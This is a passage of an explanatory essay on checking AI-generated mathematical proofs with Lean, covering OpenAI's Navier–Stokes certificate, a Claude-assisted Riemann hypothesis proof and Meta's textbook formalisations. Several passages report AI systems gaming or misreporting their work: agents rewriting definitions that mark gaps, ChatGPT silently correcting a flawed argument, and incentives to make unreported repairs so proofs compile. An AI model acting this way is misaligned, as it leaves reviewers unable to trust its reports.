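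Mistranslated statements are more common among finished proofs than among attempts, because they tend to be easier to prove. Suppose an AI system translates 1,000 hard open problems into Lean and gets 900 of the statements right. It proves 10% of the correct statements and half of the incorrect ones, which gives 90 real solutions and 50 spurious ones. Only 10% of the statements were wrong, but 36% of the certified theorems are, even though the kernel checked every proof correctly. Training a system to produce proofs that the kernel accepts is therefore much safer if somebody else has written the statement and the system can't change it.

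Agents may also pay less attention to definitions than to visible gaps. Gyevnár and DeDeo asked three AI agents to take the next step at thousands of points in nine human Lean projects. Between 59% and 92% of the agents' modifications were to definitions containing a "sorry", which marks a gap in Lean code, compared with 19% of the humans'. A faulty definition like the one above has no such marker.

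Meta's attempt to translate whole textbooks shows how much a library that compiles can differ from its source. According to Bastounis and colleagues, the company announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. One reader, Jack McCarthy, examined a book in which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements, and couldn't find a formalised statement without a fatal error. Another, Brian Nugent, found that the algebraic geometry the system had proved, about 60% of the book he examined, was exactly what Mathlib already contained. These are forum comments on individual books, so they don't give an error rate for all 26. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by using other AI systems.

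### What OpenAI's certificate covers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians have long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced that this can happen to a fluid that starts at rest, if a smooth outside force acts on it. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalise it in Lean. The certificate is about 230,000 lines long, according to Liu.

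The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of any one of four statements about the Navier–Stokes equations. Two are that solutions stay smooth, and the other two are that solutions can break down under a force. OpenAI claims to have proved the last two but says it doesn't intend to claim the prize. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports Liu's objection that this is not the unforced problem, which is the one most people mean. It also reports that the institute said on 11 September that the problem "has apparently been settled". Lean can't resolve this disagreement, because the disagreement is about which theorem was worth proving.

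Liu also cites Bastounis and colleagues for a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but their objection is different. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. They object that the code doesn't follow the written proof, so it can't show that the argument in the 166 pages people will read is correct.

They illustrate the problem with the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a proof that wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked for the same argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a valid proof using the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)². The theorem is true and the Lean proof is sound, but the original argument is still wrong. Rewarding a system only for proofs that compile gives it an incentive to make such repairs without reporting them.

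Bastounis and colleagues found that Lemma 8.6 in OpenAI's proof differs from the closest Lean theorem. The lemma bounds the solution of an equation in terms of a given function F. To control m derivatives of the solution, it uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the Lean theorem uses m + 5. Both arguments break F into waves. For a wave of frequency k, taking m derivatives multiplies its size by up to about k^m, and solving the equation can multiply it by about k again. Having m + 4 derivatives of F ensures that its waves shrink like 1/k^(m+4). Each wave's contribution to the bound therefore shrinks like k^(m+1)/k^(m+4), or 1/k³, which is fast enough for the total to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean proof uses the extra derivative to get 1/k⁴.

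The paper's bound is stronger than the Lean version, so anyone who reuses it is relying on a claim that the Lean proof doesn't establish. Nothing in this comparison suggests that the paper's bound is false.

The second mismatch is in an estimate used to show that two solutions must be the same. The Lean version contains an extra quantity, and its proof uses an easier fact where the paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform. This may be because a cited theorem cannot be used in Lean until someone has formalised it.

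Bastounis and colleagues say they are not claiming that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. OpenAI could also reply that it promised, in its code repository, formalisations of the paper's "results", not necessarily of its arguments. Scientific American wrote that certification in Lean "all but guarantees" correctness, and Quanta Magazine that it gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Both judgements are compatible with the criticism if they refer to the theorem and the formal statement is right. An independent review that included checking the formal statement was still unfinished when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote in late September.

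The critics are right that the written proof still needs referees, but they go too far in arguing that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. They prove that no program can decide, for every definition of a certain kind, whether it defines anything. No known human procedure can do this either, and referees instead ask the author to prove that the defined object exists. A translator that required the same proof would not have to solve the general problem.

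### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even integers and at points with real part ½. The locations of these zeros determine much about how the prime numbers are spread out.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, but no conventional paper. Reading the Lean code at one line per second would take more than two years of full-time work.

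The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想？* (2026) reprints their joint statement, which sets out four requirements:

| Requirement | How the communities checked it |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined Mathlib's version |
| The library compiles | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
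| It proves that statement | Two independent tools compared its theorem with a separate file that imports only Mathlib |
| The proof is valid | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

The third check guards against altered definitions. The separate file uses nothing from Alpöge's library, so nothing in his 17 million lines can change what the statement means. The exported proof also can't run any code, so a malicious program hidden in the library couldn't interfere with the checkers.

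This statement is also unusually trustworthy. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof, so Alpöge could not have tailored it to fit one. Loeffler and Stoll also tested the surrounding theory by using it to prove Dirichlet's theorem, a known result about primes.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. They covered all 175,187 modules, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The checks also confirmed an extension of the theorem to the Dirichlet L-functions, a family of related functions.

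The joint statement may have listed one check before it had finished. It names Lean's official kernel among the programs that had checked the exported proof, but *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that Sutherland's log for 22 November showed the kernel's recheck of the full export still running. The discrepancy is small, because by then the kernel had replayed every module and independent checkers had accepted the whole export.

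Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* says that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers have unnoticed bugs at once. It omits the possibility that the formal statement misstates the theorem, though that possibility is remote here. Shared bugs are also unlikely, because the checkers have different authors and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false theorem, as long as standard set theory is sound. Language models acting as judges offer no comparable guarantee.

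People have made less progress in understanding the proof. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that Alpöge wrote that the Lean code is "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and he expects much of it to prove unnecessary. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that he said he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the methods.

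By early December the Clay institute had not decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, said he was "super excited" but noted that nobody yet fully understands the proof.

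The type of evidence can greatly affect how quickly mathematicians can check a proof. Alessandro Maria Masullo shared a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still working through it after they had certified Alpöge's much longer proof.

The other claim is that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up without an outside force. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge also posted it on 20 November, with about 600,000 lines of Lean. Liu wrote that month that nobody had independently checked it and that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not released the numerical part of the proof. A Lean library alone therefore cannot settle a claim quickly, because other people also need access to the whole argument and a statement they already trust.

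### Relying on a proof and learning from it

Some machine proofs are now too long for any person to check, so without a formal check, readers can only trust the author. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes the Lean verdict on the Riemann hypothesis as the closest thing to confirmation available for now. A stricter policy would be to rely on no machine-written proof without a formal check. The incorrect proofs in First Proof support this policy, as does OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts at once.

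Under the strict policy, the 17 solutions that First Proof's referees passed in June would also have been set aside until someone formalised them, which could take a long time in fields that Mathlib barely covers. The delay is worth it for a result that other people will build on, and for any proof that a system has optimised against human or machine reviewers. It is harder to justify for a short lemma that a specialist can check in an afternoon.

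Many mathematicians would say that people in this debate overlook what proofs are for. A September 2026 declaration, initiated by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the certificate mostly confirmed what they expected. Terence Tao of UCLA had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics. They will have learned little from the proof, though it is correct, until people extract that mathematics from its 17 million lines.

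Correctness is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for a proof to be valuable. Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture was valuable despite its errors, which did little harm because experts worked through the papers line by line and found them. Journals therefore have good reason to keep asking for explanations, but not to become less careful about errors.

The two kinds of value also need separate reviews. A referee given a certificate and a written proof could read the formal statement closely, rely on the kernel to verify the theorem, and spend the remaining time checking that the text explains the argument and that its lemmas match the certified ones. A clear explanation that misrepresented the certified proof would be especially persuasive, because readers would know that the theorem was true.

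### Beyond mathematics

Formal proof works for any argument whose premises and rules someone can write down exactly. Computer programs are the main example outside mathematics. Lean FRO notes that Microsoft has used Lean to verify cryptographic algorithms in its SymCrypt library. The 34 tests per problem in Wen's experiment could miss a faulty program, whereas a proof covers every possible input. But the proof shows only that the program meets its specification, so a person still has to judge whether the specification correctly describes what the program should do.

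Parts of a research paper are also suitable for formal proof. The claim that the AI Scientist's data could contain only 162 different expressions is a small theorem about its code. A formal proof could also establish that a statistical method has its stated error rate under certain assumptions, or that an economic model has an equilibrium, as Arrow and Debreu claimed. The impossible percentages in the clinical trial report violate simple arithmetic rules.

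Lean couldn't check most of what medical reviewers missed. It could confirm that a treatment effect follows from a table of results and a statistical model, but not that the researchers concealed the allocation, measured the outcome they had planned, or recorded the data honestly, nor whether patients elsewhere would respond the same way. One of the agents' papers assumed that counting typical words is a good way to measure a personality trait. Lean couldn't check that either, because it is a question about what the measurement means.

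Formalising such an argument might still help by forcing its author to state the missing premise. The agent that wrote the alarm paper would have had to add an assumption such as "if these internal signals fail, all others fail". Lean would then accept the conclusion, and a reviewer could see exactly which assumption to reject.

Scientific models need the same kind of judgement. According to OpenAI's theorem, the equations can produce unlimited speed, which no real fluid can reach. The certificate supports this claim about the equations, but physicists still have to work out when the equations stop describing water.
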